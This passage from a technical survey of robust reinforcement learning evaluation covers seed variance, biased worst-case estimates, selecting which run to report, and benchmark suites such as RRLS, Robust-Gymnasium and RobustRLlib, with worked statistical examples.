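Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that as few as ten runs gave good confidence intervals. The two studies probably disagree partly because they tested the intervals differently. Agarwal and colleagues checked one algorithm's median and interquartile mean, pooled over 26 games. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals of all algorithms to hold at once, and they used the mean because it includes the lower tail, which matters for reliability. Robust studies are closer to this harder case, because robustness concerns the lower tail and because they have few scores to resample. Five seeds on four MuJoCo tasks give 20 scores, compared with 260 for ten runs on 26 games.

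Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should soften their claims about rankings and run more experiments that explain why a method works. For robustness, such an experiment might vary the adversary's strength on one task small enough to run with 100 seeds. Benchmark papers now report noise more openly. RRLS publishes the spread of its scores, and RobustRLlib publishes bootstrap intervals.

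### The lowest of many noisy scores

Studies estimate the return in each test environment from a few episodes, so some estimates are too high and others too low. The worst-case return is the minimum of these estimates, so it tends to be too low. Tuning has the opposite bias, because it picks the highest of many noisy scores.

Suppose a policy's true return is 3,000 in each of ten test environments, and its episodes vary with a standard deviation of 1,000. With five episodes per environment, each average has a standard error of 1,000/√5 ≈ 447. The lowest of ten independent normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the expected worst-case score is

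$$3{,}000 - 1.54 \times 447 \approx 2{,}312.$$

A steadier policy, with an episode standard deviation of 200 and the same true returns, has an expected score of 2,862. A study would therefore show about 550 points of protection that don't exist. If the steadier policy is also the robust one and its nominal return is 300 points lower, the user gives up those 300 points for no improvement in worst-case return. In the study's results, the loss would appear to be 0.55 points of nominal return for each point of protection.

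A steady policy may be worth some loss in average return. If single bad episodes matter, the study should report a low percentile of episode returns, which measures them directly.

The error grows with the number of environments and shrinks with the number of episodes. The table gives the expected worst-case score of the erratic policy, whose true worst case is always 3,000.

| Test environments | 5 episodes each | 30 episodes each | 100 episodes each |
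|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,312 | 2,719 | 2,846 |
| 100 | 1,879 | 2,542 | 2,749 |
| 1,000 | 1,550 | 2,408 | 2,676 |

A fine grid is better at finding the true worst case, but with more test points, noise is also more likely to push the lowest score below the true minimum. Tanabe and colleagues' largest tasks had 1,000 test points with 30 episodes each. The table exaggerates the error for most real tests, because the true returns usually differ between environments. If the true return in one environment is 1,500 lower than in all the others, that environment will nearly always have the lowest score, and the error almost disappears.

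More training seeds don't necessarily help. If a study takes the minimum for each seed and then averages over ten seeds, the expected result is still 2,312, because each minimum is too low. Averaging over the seeds before taking the minimum raises the expected result to about 2,782 if the ten policies are equally good. But if different policies fail in different environments, averaging first hides real failures.

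The same problem affects tests with many adversaries. Liang and colleagues, for example, trained 100 of each learned type. If each adversary is run for only a few episodes, the lowest measured return can fall below the policy's real worst case.

There are several remedies, and they need no further training:

- **More episodes.** Going from 5 to 100 episodes reduces the error by a factor of about 4.5.
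- **Fresh episodes for the worst environment.** The study finds the environment with the lowest score, runs new episodes there and reports only those. In the example, the expected score is then exactly 3,000.
- **An interval for the minimum.** With ten environments and equal standard errors, the interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the lowest score to 2.81 above it. The upper limit needs the larger multiplier because ten environments had the chance to look bad by luck.

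Fresh episodes can err in the other direction. If the true return is 2,700 in one environment and 3,000 in the other nine, five episodes identify the worst one only about a quarter of the time. The fresh episodes therefore average about 2,927, more than 200 points above the true minimum. Re-testing the lowest few environments with many more episodes reduces this risk.

In the original example, the interval would typically run from about 1,435 to 3,567 for the erratic policy and from 2,687 to 3,113 for the steady one. The second interval lies entirely within the first, so a reader would see that the study hadn't established any protection. These figures are calculated with known standard deviations, and estimating them from five episodes would make the intervals wider. A plain bootstrap of the minimum isn't a substitute, because resampling adds noise to already noisy scores and pushes the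 minimum down further.

### Which policy represents the method

After training several policies, researchers have to decide which to report. Of the seven papers whose practice Henderson and colleagues listed, two reported only the top few runs. *Let's Play Again* (2019), which examines how much the scores of individual trained Atari agents vary, warns that researchers who select seeds can create a multiple-comparisons problem without noticing. The best run tends to look better when there are more runs to choose from.

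Selecting the best run favors whichever method varies more across seeds. In an invented example, standard training averages 4,000 with a standard deviation of 800. Robust training averages 3,600, a true drop of 400, but its standard deviation may be small or large.

| Reported policy | Standard | Robust, SD 400 | Cost | Robust, SD 1,200 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all runs | 4,000 | 3,600 | 400 | 3,600 | 400 |
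| Best of five runs | 4,930 | 4,065 | 865 | 4,996 | −66 |

Reporting only the best run more than doubles the measured cost of robustness if robust training makes results more consistent, and reduces it to zero if robust training makes them less consistent. Pinto and colleagues' Hopper results fit the first case, since RARL beat TRPO on average but not when only the best policies were compared.

Reporting the best run is legitimate if both methods get the same number of runs and each method's nominal and worst-case scores come from the same policy. A trained policy is fixed, so a company that trains 50 in simulation can deploy the best one. The cost of robustness is also defined against the best standard policy available. But a reader who trains the method once shouldn't expect to reproduce the best run's scores.

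The choice of checkpoint within a run can matter just as much. The Atari algorithm CURL was scored by taking the maximum over several evaluations, and it seemed better than another algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its scores rose far above those reported for CURL.

Papers on observation errors often report a typical policy instead of the best one. Liang and colleagues reported a typical policy out of 30, and Nakanishi and colleagues reported the median run. This avoids the bias toward lucky runs and gives results for a real policy. Patterson and colleagues point out that the mean usually doesn't describe any single policy.

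The median policy is typical only in the score used to rank it. Suppose researchers rank 30 policies by their return under attack. The median return under attack is then a fairly precise estimate, about as good as an average over 19 runs. But if nominal return is unrelated to return under attack across seeds, the median policy's nominal return is a single random draw, as imprecise as a study with one seed. Even with a correlation of 0.5, its standard deviation is still 87% of the full spread across seeds. If researchers rank by nominal return instead, the return under attack becomes the imprecise score.

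The costs calculated from Liang and colleagues' Walker2d results ranged from −779 to 630 points. If nominal return varied by 20% across seeds, and the ranking used to pick the median policy didn't depend on it, the difference between two median policies would have a standard deviation of about 1,265 points, and none of those costs would stand out from noise. The gains under the strongest attack could still be reliable, since the largest was 1,918 points and ranking policies by return under attack would have made those scores precise. Reporting nominal return and return under attack for all 30 policies would show whether the differences exceed the noise, without any additional training.

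### When adversarial training works for some seeds only

The choice of summary matters most when seeds fall into separate groups. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) found such a case in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They used PPO to train simulated robots to drive to randomly placed goals. A learned adversary then perturbed the robot's actions to steer it to a different goal that the adversary chose.

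Standard policies already differed in how easily the adversary could steer them. To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained policies for a two-wheeled robot with 15 more seeds. Policies that often used the largest possible action in either direction were harder to attack. A study with a few standard seeds could therefore end up with a mostly robust or mostly vulnerable baseline, and the measured protection would change accordingly.

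For adversarial training, Lee and colleagues took vulnerable policies from five seeds and continued to train them under attack. Three became robust and two stayed vulnerable, and the same split held when the researchers trained new adversaries against the finished policies. The table shows the average number of goals reached per episode, with the spread reported in the paper.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
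|---|---|---|
| Robot's own goals, no attack | 11.5 ± 1.97 | 9.44 ± 3.21 |
| Robot's own goals, under attack | 0.96 ± 0.85 | 5.72 ± 4.61 |
| Adversary's goals, under attack | 10.82 ± 3.01 | 6.04 ± 4.89 |

On average, the method loses about 2 goals per episode, or 18%, without an attack and gains 4.8 goals under attack. Probably none of the five policies matches these averages. If the two vulnerable policies still scored about one goal under attack, the other three must have scored about nine. The median policy would then score about nine goals, and a paper that reported only that policy would hide the fact that two of the five failed. If one more had failed, the median would drop to about one goal and the method would look useless.

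The 18% drop in nominal return is uncertain. If the spreads describe differences between the five seeds, the standard error of the drop is about 1.7 goals, almost as large as the drop itself. Comparing each policy with itself before and after training would be more precise, but the averages don't allow this. It is also unclear whether the robust or the vulnerable policies lost the nominal return. If the vulnerable ones lost most of it, a user who discarded them would lose much less than 18%. All five policies were vulnerable at the start, so the gain in robustness is probably larger than it would be for randomly chosen seeds, some of which would have resisted the attack anyway.

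Lee and colleagues suspect that the adversary was too strong for the two failed seeds, so training produced only bad outcomes and gave the policies nothing useful to learn from. They suggest strengthening the attack gradually. If they are right, the failures come from the training procedure, and a better schedule would prevent them.

Agarwal and colleagues' performance profile would show such a split directly. It plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score. At five goals under attack, it would show roughly 60% of the adversarially trained policies above that score.

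*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses a stricter rule in its automated system for improving controllers. The system measures the standard deviation of a fixed baseline across seeds, re-runs its best candidates on new seeds, and accepts an improvement only if it is at least twice that standard deviation and every new seed meets the safety constraints. If resisting the attack were a safety constraint, Lee and colleagues' adversarial training would fail this test because of the two vulnerable policies. A user who can attack each policy before deployment could still train five and keep the three that resist.

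## Benchmark suites with fixed perturbation sets: RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium

A shared benchmark gives researchers less influence over the reported cost of robustness, because everyone uses the same tasks, perturbation ranges and training budget, and nobody can pick the range that suits their method. But the designers' choices then affect every study that uses the benchmark. If the designers leave out the nominal return, those studies usually leave it out too.

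Robust reinforcement learning got such benchmarks late. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022) surveyed methods for perturbed dynamics, actions and observations. Zouitine and colleagues cite that survey when they say the field had no standardized tests, which made results hard to reproduce and compare. They released the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) in June 2024 to fill this gap.

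The older Real-World RL Suite covers some of the same problems. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2020) listed nine difficulties that arise when an agent controls a real system, and built the suite by adding matching perturbations to the DeepMind Control Suite. After calibrating each difficulty, they combined several in one environment and ran two leading standard agents on it. Both failed quickly, even though each perturbation was mild.

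These combined tasks fix the mixture of disturbances, so researchers can't test one convenient disturbance at a time. Elsewhere in the suite, users choose the perturbation sizes themselves. Chen and colleagues later counted no robust methods among those evaluated in the suite. Its published results therefore show how fragile standard agents are, but not how much nominal return a robust agent gives up.

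### The perturbation ranges in RRLS

RRLS has six MuJoCo tasks: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Inverted Pendulum and Humanoid Standup. Each has ranges for one, two or three physical parameters (only one or two for the pendulum), based on the ranges that Tanabe and colleagues used for M2TD3. In the simplest HalfCheetah task, for example, floor friction ranges from 0.1 to 3.0, with a reference value of 0.4. RRLS also has a set of adversarial forces for each task, taken from RARL. It limits every force component to between −3 and 3, whereas Pinto and colleagues' RARL paper doesn't state its force limit.

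The reference values are the parameters of the nominal environment, and they often lie near the edge of the range. The table shows this for the hardest version of three tasks. The last column, calculated from the published ranges, is the share of each range above the reference value.

| Task | Parameter | Range | Reference | Share above reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torso mass | 0.1 to 3.0 | 0.33 | 92% |
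| Ant | Front left leg mass | 0.01 to 3.0 | 0.04 | 99% |
| Ant | Front right leg mass | 0.01 to 3.0 | 0.06 | 98% |
| HalfCheetah | Friction | 0.1 to 4.0 | 0.4 | 92% |
| HalfCheetah | Torso mass | 0.1 to 7.0 | 6.36 | 9% |
| HalfCheetah | Back thigh mass | 0.1 to 3.0 | 1.53 | 51% |
| Hopper | Friction | 0.1 to 3.0 | 1.00 | 69% |
| Hopper | Torso mass | 0.1 to 3.0 | 3.53 | 0% |
| Hopper | Thigh mass | 0.1 to 4.0 | 3.93 | 2% |

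The nominal Ant's parameters lie in a corner of the test range. In a test environment drawn uniformly from that range, the front left leg has a mass of about 1.5 on average, 38 times the reference mass. A standard policy trained on the nominal Ant is therefore tested on a very different robot in nearly every test, which lowers its score and makes robust methods look better by comparison. Mankowitz and colleagues saw the same effect when they moved the nominal environment closer to the test values and the standard agent improved.

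The nominal Hopper falls outside its perturbation range, since its torso weighs 3.53 and the heaviest torso in the range weighs 3.0. For a policy trained on that range, the nominal environment is therefore a held-out perturbation. Any nominal return the policy loses is due partly to this mismatch and partly to the caution needed to handle a wide range.

### What the RRLS experiments found

Zouitine and colleagues ran five methods on the three-parameter versions of all tasks except the pendulum. They trained plain TD3 at the reference values, and domain randomization and M2TD3 on the parameter range used in the test. The other two methods were RARL and NR-MDP, the noisy version of Tessler and colleagues' action-robust method. As in the earlier Walker example, they used TD3 as the base learner for every method, trained for five million steps with ten seeds, and tested on a uniform grid of environments.

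Zouitine and colleagues converted each raw score v to

$$S = \frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}|},$$

which sets plain TD3 to 0 and M2TD3 to 1 on every task. The table gives the averages over the five tasks, with the reported spread.

| Method | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
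| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| Plain TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.60 | 0.00 ± 0.68 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

The methods rank roughly according to what they optimize, with M2TD3 leading on worst-case performance and domain randomization on average performance. RARL improves worst-case performance but falls below plain TD3 on average, and Zouitine and colleagues present it as an example of a robust policy that may be of little practical use.

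The spreads are large, but they are standard deviations across seeds, averaged over the five tasks, so they don't directly give the uncertainty of the five-task averages. If the tasks are independent and the two reference scores are exact, M2TD3's worst-case lead over domain randomization (0.48) is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be noise. Domain randomization's lead in average score (0.68) is much better supported, at about 3.5 standard errors.

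M2TD3's worst-case lead over domain randomization is clear on only one task, Ant, where it is nearly ten standard errors. The lead is 1.8 standard errors on Walker and about half a standard error on Hopper and Humanoid Standup, while domain randomization is slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. Humanoid Standup still contributes two fifths of M2TD3's overall lead.

RARL's average score combines opposite results. On Ant, it earned an average return of 4,651, compared with 2,600 for plain TD3. On HalfCheetah, it earned 207, compared with 2,351. In Pinto and colleagues' original tests, RARL beat its baseline on HalfCheetah, but they used a different base learner and kept the test closer to the nominal robot. (The RRLS paper says that RARL beats domain randomization in the worst case on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. According to its tables, RARL loses on those three tasks and wins on the other two.)

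### What a normalized score conceals

A normalized score of 1 stands for very different gains on different tasks. The raw worst-case returns show how large one unit is.

| Task | Plain TD3 | Domain randomization | M2TD3 | One unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 | 20 | 2,323 | 2,446 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 | 2,211 | 2,032 | 2,578 |
| Hopper | 69 | 245 | 274 | 204 |
| Humanoid Standup | 64,577 | 64,887 | 71,901 | 7,324 |
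| Walker | 114 | 1,318 | 2,214 | 2,100 |

On Hopper, the target score of 1 corresponds to a return of only 274. Standard PPO earned about 3,000 on the nominal Hopper in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, so M2TD3's policies do badly in the worst environment even though the normalized score makes them look successful. On Humanoid Standup, the unit is uncertain because the difference between M2TD3 and TD3 is less than one standard error. If the true difference were half as large, the other methods' scores on that task would double in size.

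Percentages based on normalized scores are also misleading. Domain randomization has a normalized average return of 1.15 on Humanoid Standup and 1.22 on Walker, which look like leads of 15% and 22% over M2TD3. In raw return, the leads are 1% and 7%.

The main problem with using this formula to measure the cost of robustness is that it leaves out nominal return. Both v and the two reference scores come from the grid. Suppose plain TD3 earns 5,000 on the nominal Walker. The cost of robustness is 200 points if M2TD3 earns 4,800 there and 2,000 points if it earns 3,000, but M2TD3's normalized score is 1 in both cases.

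The missing nominal returns could change the conclusion on some tasks. On Hopper, M2TD3 scores 204 points higher than TD3 in the worst case. A 7% nominal loss, or about 210 points on a return of 3,000, would exceed that gain. On Ant, the worst-case gain is 2,446 points, so the same percentage loss would be small by comparison.

The appendix of the RRLS paper gives raw worst-case and average returns but no return at the reference parameters, and the training curves don't reliably show it. TD3 was trained at the reference parameters, so its curve presumably shows its nominal return. Domain randomization changed the parameters every episode, so its curve most likely shows an average over the range. The paper reports that M2TD3 had the highest curve on Walker after five million steps, but this isn't evidence of a negative cost of robustness unless the curves measure return in the same environment.

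Zouitine and colleagues also scored NR-MDP against its own trained adversary. The results give a hint about nominal return because the adversary interferes with the motor commands but leaves masses and friction at their reference values. The table compares these scores with NR-MDP's results on the grid.

| Task | Against its own adversary | Average over the grid | Worst case on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
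| Ant | 5,580 | 4,198 | −745 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,990 | 1,389 | −819 |
| Hopper | 3,140 | 340 | 6 |
| Humanoid Standup | 93,700 | 92,972 | 48,318 |
| Walker | 5,170 | 1,501 | 16 |

On HalfCheetah, NR-MDP earned almost 11,000 points in nominal physics even with an adversary interfering, and about an eighth of that on the grid. Its return without the adversary is probably at least as high, because a trained adversary normally lowers the return. Its normalized scores, −0.58 in both columns, don't show that it performs well on the robot it trained on. Its grid scores are low because it trained on altered actions, while the test altered mass and friction.

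### Choices that RRLS settles

RRLS avoids several practices that distort comparisons. Researchers can't adjust the published range after seeing their results, and the baseline gets the same base learner and number of steps as the robust methods. RRLS also runs ten seeds, more than many studies do, and its tables include spreads.

RRLS also fixes other evaluation choices. Methods that train on a range of perturbations are tested on the same range, so the results can't show what happens just outside it. Perturbations are limited to physical parameters and forces, and the standard test keeps them constant during each episode. The setup favors M2TD3, because the ranges derive from its original experiments and it runs on its inventors' code, while the settings for TD3 come from a general-purpose library. For example, TD3 learns from 256 stored steps at a time and M2TD3 from 100. The paper doesn't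 describe any tuning that would show whether such differences matter.

For an action adversary, Tessler and colleagues define α as the adversary's share of the executed action, but the RRLS paper defines it as the agent's share. A user who copied the original setting of 0.1 into the RRLS formula would give the adversary 90% of the control.

Adding the nominal return would take almost no computing time. With ten values for each of three parameters, the grid has 1,000 environments, so testing one method on one task takes 50,000 episodes at five episodes per environment and ten seeds. Running the same ten policies for 100 episodes each in the nominal environment would add 1,000 episodes, or 2%, with no extra training. The RRLS paper already gives the reference values, and users can set them directly. On Hopper, they would have to test the nominal environment separately because the grid can't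 include it.

Later comparisons with M2TD3 differ in their settings and results. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) introduced IWOCS, a method that replaces the robust problem with a series of ordinary ones, and tested it on tasks with the same names as those in RRLS. On Hopper with two uncertain parameters, IWOCS scored 32.7 in the worst case and M2TD3 scored 5.3 in the same units. The best possible policy is at least as good as IWOCS, so M2TD3 reached at most about a sixth of the attainable worst-case score. On HalfCheetah with three uncertain parameters, M2TD3 scored higher, with 0.93 against 0.25 for IWOCS.

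If plain TD3 scored zero on that Hopper task, IWOCS would get a normalized score of about 6 under the RRLS formula. That one score would add 1.2 to an average over five tasks, which is more than M2TD3's entire average. Scores measured in units of one method's gain are hard to interpret when that method is far from optimal.

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its own method with M2TD3 and domain randomization. Unlike RRLS, it reports nominal return for five MuJoCo tasks, but it trains for only 1.5 million steps, fewer than RRLS. In the RRLS training curves, the robust methods learned more slowly than TD3 at first, so the shorter training could make M2TD3's nominal return look worse than it would be after full training.

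### Robust-Gymnasium

Gu and colleagues presented Robust-Gymnasium at ICLR 2025. It covers many more kinds of perturbation than RRLS. The paper describes over sixty tasks, from simple games and MuJoCo robots to robot arms, dexterous hands, tasks with safety constraints and teams of agents, and the online documentation now puts the number of tasks at 170 or more. Two studies that use the suite may therefore have no task in common.

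Modules called disruptors perturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. The user combines a task with one or more disruptors and picks a mode. The modes are random perturbations, perturbations chosen by an adversary, changes to the robot's own body and changes to its surroundings. Perturbations can occur at every step, once per episode or at intervals.

The suite's in-training tests apply the perturbation during both training and testing, while its post-training tests apply it only to the finished policy. Neither measures the cost of robustness, which requires scoring a noise-trained policy without noise. A score under noise combines the return given up for robustness with the return lost to noise during the test.

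Gu and colleagues ran ten algorithms in four groups:

- Standard: PPO and SAC.
- Robust: ATLA, OMPO, RSC and DBC.
- Safety-constrained: PCRPO and CRPO.
- Multi-agent: MAPPO and IPPO.

Robust-Gymnasium used three seeds for single-agent tasks and five for multi-agent tasks, with the same seeds for all baselines. If returns vary by 20% across seeds, three seeds are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 46% or larger.

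They present most results as learning curves. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the PPO results on HalfCheetah as numbers. PPO scored 5,751 without noise.

| Where the noise entered | When | Noise of 0.10 | Noise of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Testing only | 901 (−84%) | 616 (−89%) |
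| Actions | Testing only | 3,790 (−34%) | 3,072 (−47%) |
| Reward | Training only | 6,812 (+18%) | 6,351 (+10%) |

The first two rows measure how fragile ordinary PPO is. Wibowo and colleagues point out that noise of equal size isn't necessarily an equally strong perturbation to sensors and motors, so these rows don't establish that PPO is more sensitive to its sensors than to its motors. Even within one observation, an error of 0.1 means something different for a joint position than for a joint velocity.

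Only the last row measures how robust training changes nominal return. Training with noisy rewards raised it by 1,061 points at the lower noise level and by 600 at the higher. With three seeds, these gains are uncertain. If returns vary by 20% across seeds, the larger gain is only about 1.1 standard errors. PPO was also a weak standard policy on this task, since SAC earned almost 11,000 in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests. The result could mean that noisy rewards help PPO learn, but it is poor evidence that robustness doesn't reduce nominal return.

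The settings listed for the SAC baseline in Robust-Gymnasium look unfavorable. Its replay buffer holds 4,096 steps, about four HalfCheetah episodes, while TD3's in RRLS holds a million. Its networks have two layers of 64 units, while RSC's have three layers of 256. If these settings are not misprints, SAC probably learned less than it could have, and anyone who reused them would understate the cost of robustness.

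The results for robust methods depend heavily on the perturbation used. In two robot-arm tasks, RSC performed more steadily than ATLA and DBC when the perturbation changed two features of the scene together, such as the distance to a door and the height of its handle. RSC comes from work on misleading correlations of this kind, while ATLA was built to withstand false observations, so this perturbation belonged to a held-out family for ATLA.

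OMPO lost a lot of return on Ant when gravity and wind varied. Gravity ranged from 9.81, its normal value on Earth, to almost 20, so the robot was never lighter than normal and was on average 50% heavier. As in RRLS, the nominal environment is at the edge of the range, so part of the loss may simply reflect a harder task.

The suite also includes an adversary based on a language model, which receives the observed state and the reward and returns a slightly altered state. This attack reduced PPO's performance on Ant more than uniform random noise from the same range, 0.2 to 0.8. Because such noise is always positive, it resembles a sensor that consistently reads too high. This adversary is hard to hold constant, because replacing the language model with a newer one could change the strength of the attack even if the benchmark stayed the same.

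### The sizes that Robust-Gymnasium leaves open

Robust-Gymnasium ends the practice of testing a method only in the environment and against the kind of perturbation it was designed for, but researchers still have to choose the size of the perturbation. Gu and colleagues warn that when researchers select disturbance parameters, "the choice can significantly affect the evaluation of various RL algorithms." They used noise of 0.1 or 0.15 for standard and multi-agent methods but 0.15 or 0.3 for safety-constrained ones, so the sizes of the performance drops can't be compared across groups.

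The paper describes the second parameter of its noise distribution as a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another. A variance of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32, more than three times the noise Gu and colleagues report using.

Anyone who follows the suite's protocol adopts its other choices, such as using three seeds for single-agent tasks and making comparisons that mix the cost of robustness with damage from noise. Users can separate the cost from the damage by scoring their noise-trained policies in the clean environment, as Gu and colleagues did for reward noise.

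Later papers have reused the suite's categories more than its settings. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, has the same four types of disruptor. Its perturbations are new and include altered gravity, friction between fingertip and key, and a shifted starting position for each hand. Gu is the corresponding author, so this isn't independent adoption.

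Perturbed actions and starting positions hurt PPO most, and perturbed gravity and friction hurt it less. On HalfCheetah, observation noise had hurt PPO far more than action noise. The tasks and noise levels differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the most harmful family of perturbations may vary between benchmarks. Xu and colleagues also publish standard perturbation levels and plot results from the clean environment as a reference, which shows how much each perturbation hurts PPO. They could also show the cost of robustness by taking the policies trained under perturbation and scoring them in the clean environment.

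*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), a study of planning methods for robot control, takes its disturbance categories from Gu and colleagues and applies five types, all only after training. It uses one fixed seed for all random draws, so the disturbances are repeatable but the test covers only one set of draws. It leaves out one object-picking task because applying the disturbance crashed the simulator.

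In the same simulator, SAPIEN, the researchers couldn't apply a steady force directly, so they added to the robot's velocity at every step instead. They describe the effect as equivalent, but a force changes the velocity of a heavy part less than that of a light one, while an added velocity changes both equally. Two disturbances with the same name and magnitude can therefore differ in strength.

### Benchmarks for a known target environment

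*ODRL* (2024) addresses a related problem, in which an agent learns in a source environment, such as a simulator, and has to perform in a target environment with different dynamics. The agent can also learn from the target environment, either by acting in it or from recorded data. It therefore adapts to a known change, whereas a robust policy has to cope with changes it can't identify in advance.

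The benchmark implements each algorithm in a single file, which removes some differences between codebases, and it covers many kinds of change. Its tasks mainly transfer policies from one simulator to another, and its designers concede that a real robot may face several changes at once. Return in the target environment is the score that matters. A policy may give up a lot of return in the source environment to do well in the target environment, but this doesn't affect a user who never deploys it in the source environment.

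No method in ODRL's experiments led under every kind of change. Wibowo and colleagues report a similar pattern for RL-ViGen, a benchmark of visual changes. On its robot-hand tasks, the method PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate under large color changes and 81% under large camera shifts, while SGQN lost 64% under the color changes and 43% under the camera shifts. An average over both changes would depend on how many tests of each the benchmark's designers included.

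## The 2026 comparisons: RobustRLlib and RoAd-RL

RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium gave researchers common tasks, but Chen and colleagues count only four robust methods in the published results of each suite. According to the 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, both suites are still young and not widely used. RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, collects 17 robust algorithms in one library and tests most of them under the same conditions. RoAd-RL, a smaller library that Mohan and colleagues released in June 2026, compares defenses that users can add to a trained policy without retraining it.

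### The main grid of RobustRLlib

The main comparison covers 20 algorithms, 14 robust and 6 standard, and 220 perturbation settings. Eight of the algorithms learn online, by acting in a simulator, and twelve learn offline, from recorded data. Each group has six tasks and its own 110 settings, so no algorithm is tested on all 220. Both groups include Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The online group adds a reaching arm, a maze and car racing, and the offline group adds a robot hand that opens a door, a different maze and a lunar lander. Chen and colleagues trained every algorithm with five seeds and ran 20 episodes per setting.

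Each setting changes one quantity, and the settings are grouped into four levels by how far they are from nominal. The table gives examples as changes from the nominal value. Actuator gear is the torque a motor delivers per unit of command.

| Task and quantity | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, gravity | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% | ±40% |
| Reaching arm, actuator gear | −60% | −80% | −90% | +100% |
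| Car racing, surface friction | ±10% | +20% | −20% | −30%, −40% |

The same level stands for different amounts of change in different tasks. The reaching arm already loses 60% of its torque at level 1, while Hopper's gravity changes by at most 40% at any level. In car racing, 20% more friction is level 2 and 20% less is level 3. Attacks on the agent's actions in the mazes have no natural measure of distance. Pushing against the chosen command is the mildest level in the online maze and the harshest in the offline one.

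Of the grid's 220 settings, 212 change physical quantities such as gravity, body size, friction, motor strength or wind, and the other eight are attacks on actions. None adds errors to the observations or delays them, though Chen and colleagues test those perturbations in a separate, smaller experiment. For methods that train against false observations, such as ATLA, every test in the main grid therefore belongs to a held-out family.

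### The lead of the robust group

The robust group scored higher than the standard group at every level. Both groups' scores fell between level 1, the mildest test, and level 4, the harshest, but the robust group lost 5.2 more normalized points, so its lead shrank from 10.3 to 5.1.

In RobustRLlib, the robust agents' lead is largest where the environment has changed least. If they had given up nominal return for protection, their lead should grow with the perturbation, as it does in the worked example, where policy B trails A by 20 points in the nominal environment and pulls ahead as the perturbation grows. One explanation is that the robust agents were better trained, or had better base learners, and would also have led in the nominal environment. Another is that harsh perturbations shrink all scores. If every policy at level 4 kept half of its level 1 score, a lead of 10.3 would shrink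 to about 5.1 without any difference in robustness. Under either explanation, the lead is weak evidence that robust training made the policies better at withstanding change.

The two groups also differ in make-up: six of the 14 robust methods learn online, compared with two of the six standard ones. If online agents scored 90, offline agents scored 60, and robust training had no effect, the robust group would average 72.9 and the standard group 70. That lead of almost three points would come only from the robust group's larger share of online agents.

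### Paired and pooled gain

Chen and colleagues report two kinds of gain for each family of methods. The pooled gain is the family's average score minus the average score of all six standard agents. The paired gain compares each method with its own base learner under the same conditions and averages the differences. Although the methods are paired with their base learners, the training runs are not matched by seed.

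The table shows both gains in normalized points, with 95% bootstrap intervals. The last column gives the number of methods in each family that have a matching base learner in the comparison.

| Family | Paired gain | Pooled gain | Methods with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes to the learner | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) | 3 of 3 |
| Online, changes to the environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) | 2 of 3 |
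| Offline, changes to the learner | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) | 1 of 3 |
| Offline, changes to the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) | 1 of 2 |
| Offline, generative models | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) | 3 of 3 |

The generative family shows best how the two measures differ. Its three methods learn a model of the dynamics from recorded data and use futures generated by the model to train the policy. All three build on the same base learner, implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline method that avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the data. Write F for the family's average score and P for the average of the six standard agents. Then

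$$(F - P) - (F - \text{IQL}) = \text{IQL} - P = 9.8 - 2.5 = 7.3.$$

IQL, which has no robust component, scores 7.3 points above the standard average. This difference accounts for about three quarters of the family's pooled gain, and the interval for the remaining 2.5 points includes zero. The family ranks first of the five by pooled gain but fourth by paired gain.

The pooled comparison also mixes scores from different tasks. Two of the six standard agents, PPO and SAC, ran on the online tasks, so the generative family's pooled gain is partly based on comparing scores for opening a door and landing a spacecraft with scores for car racing and reaching. The paired gain avoids this problem because IQL ran on the same tasks as the methods built on it.

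The pooled gains average about 7.9 points over all 14 robust methods, while the paired gains average about 4.1 points over the ten methods with a matching base learner. The two averages cover slightly different sets of methods, but the comparison suggests that roughly half of the pooled gain comes from the base learners.

The paired column omits RFQI, RORL and RAMBO, three offline methods with no matching base learner. The published figures imply that ATLA's offline version, which scored 3.8 points above IQL, was about 11.1 points above the average of the six standard agents. For the family to average 2.9 points above them, RFQI and RORL must have averaged about 1.2 points below. The paired gain for this family therefore describes the best case.

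The intervals come from resampling the five seeds of each method on each task. They show how much the result could change with other training runs, but not with other tasks or other methods of the same family. Where only one method has a match, the figure describes that method alone.

### Longer training and task-specific settings

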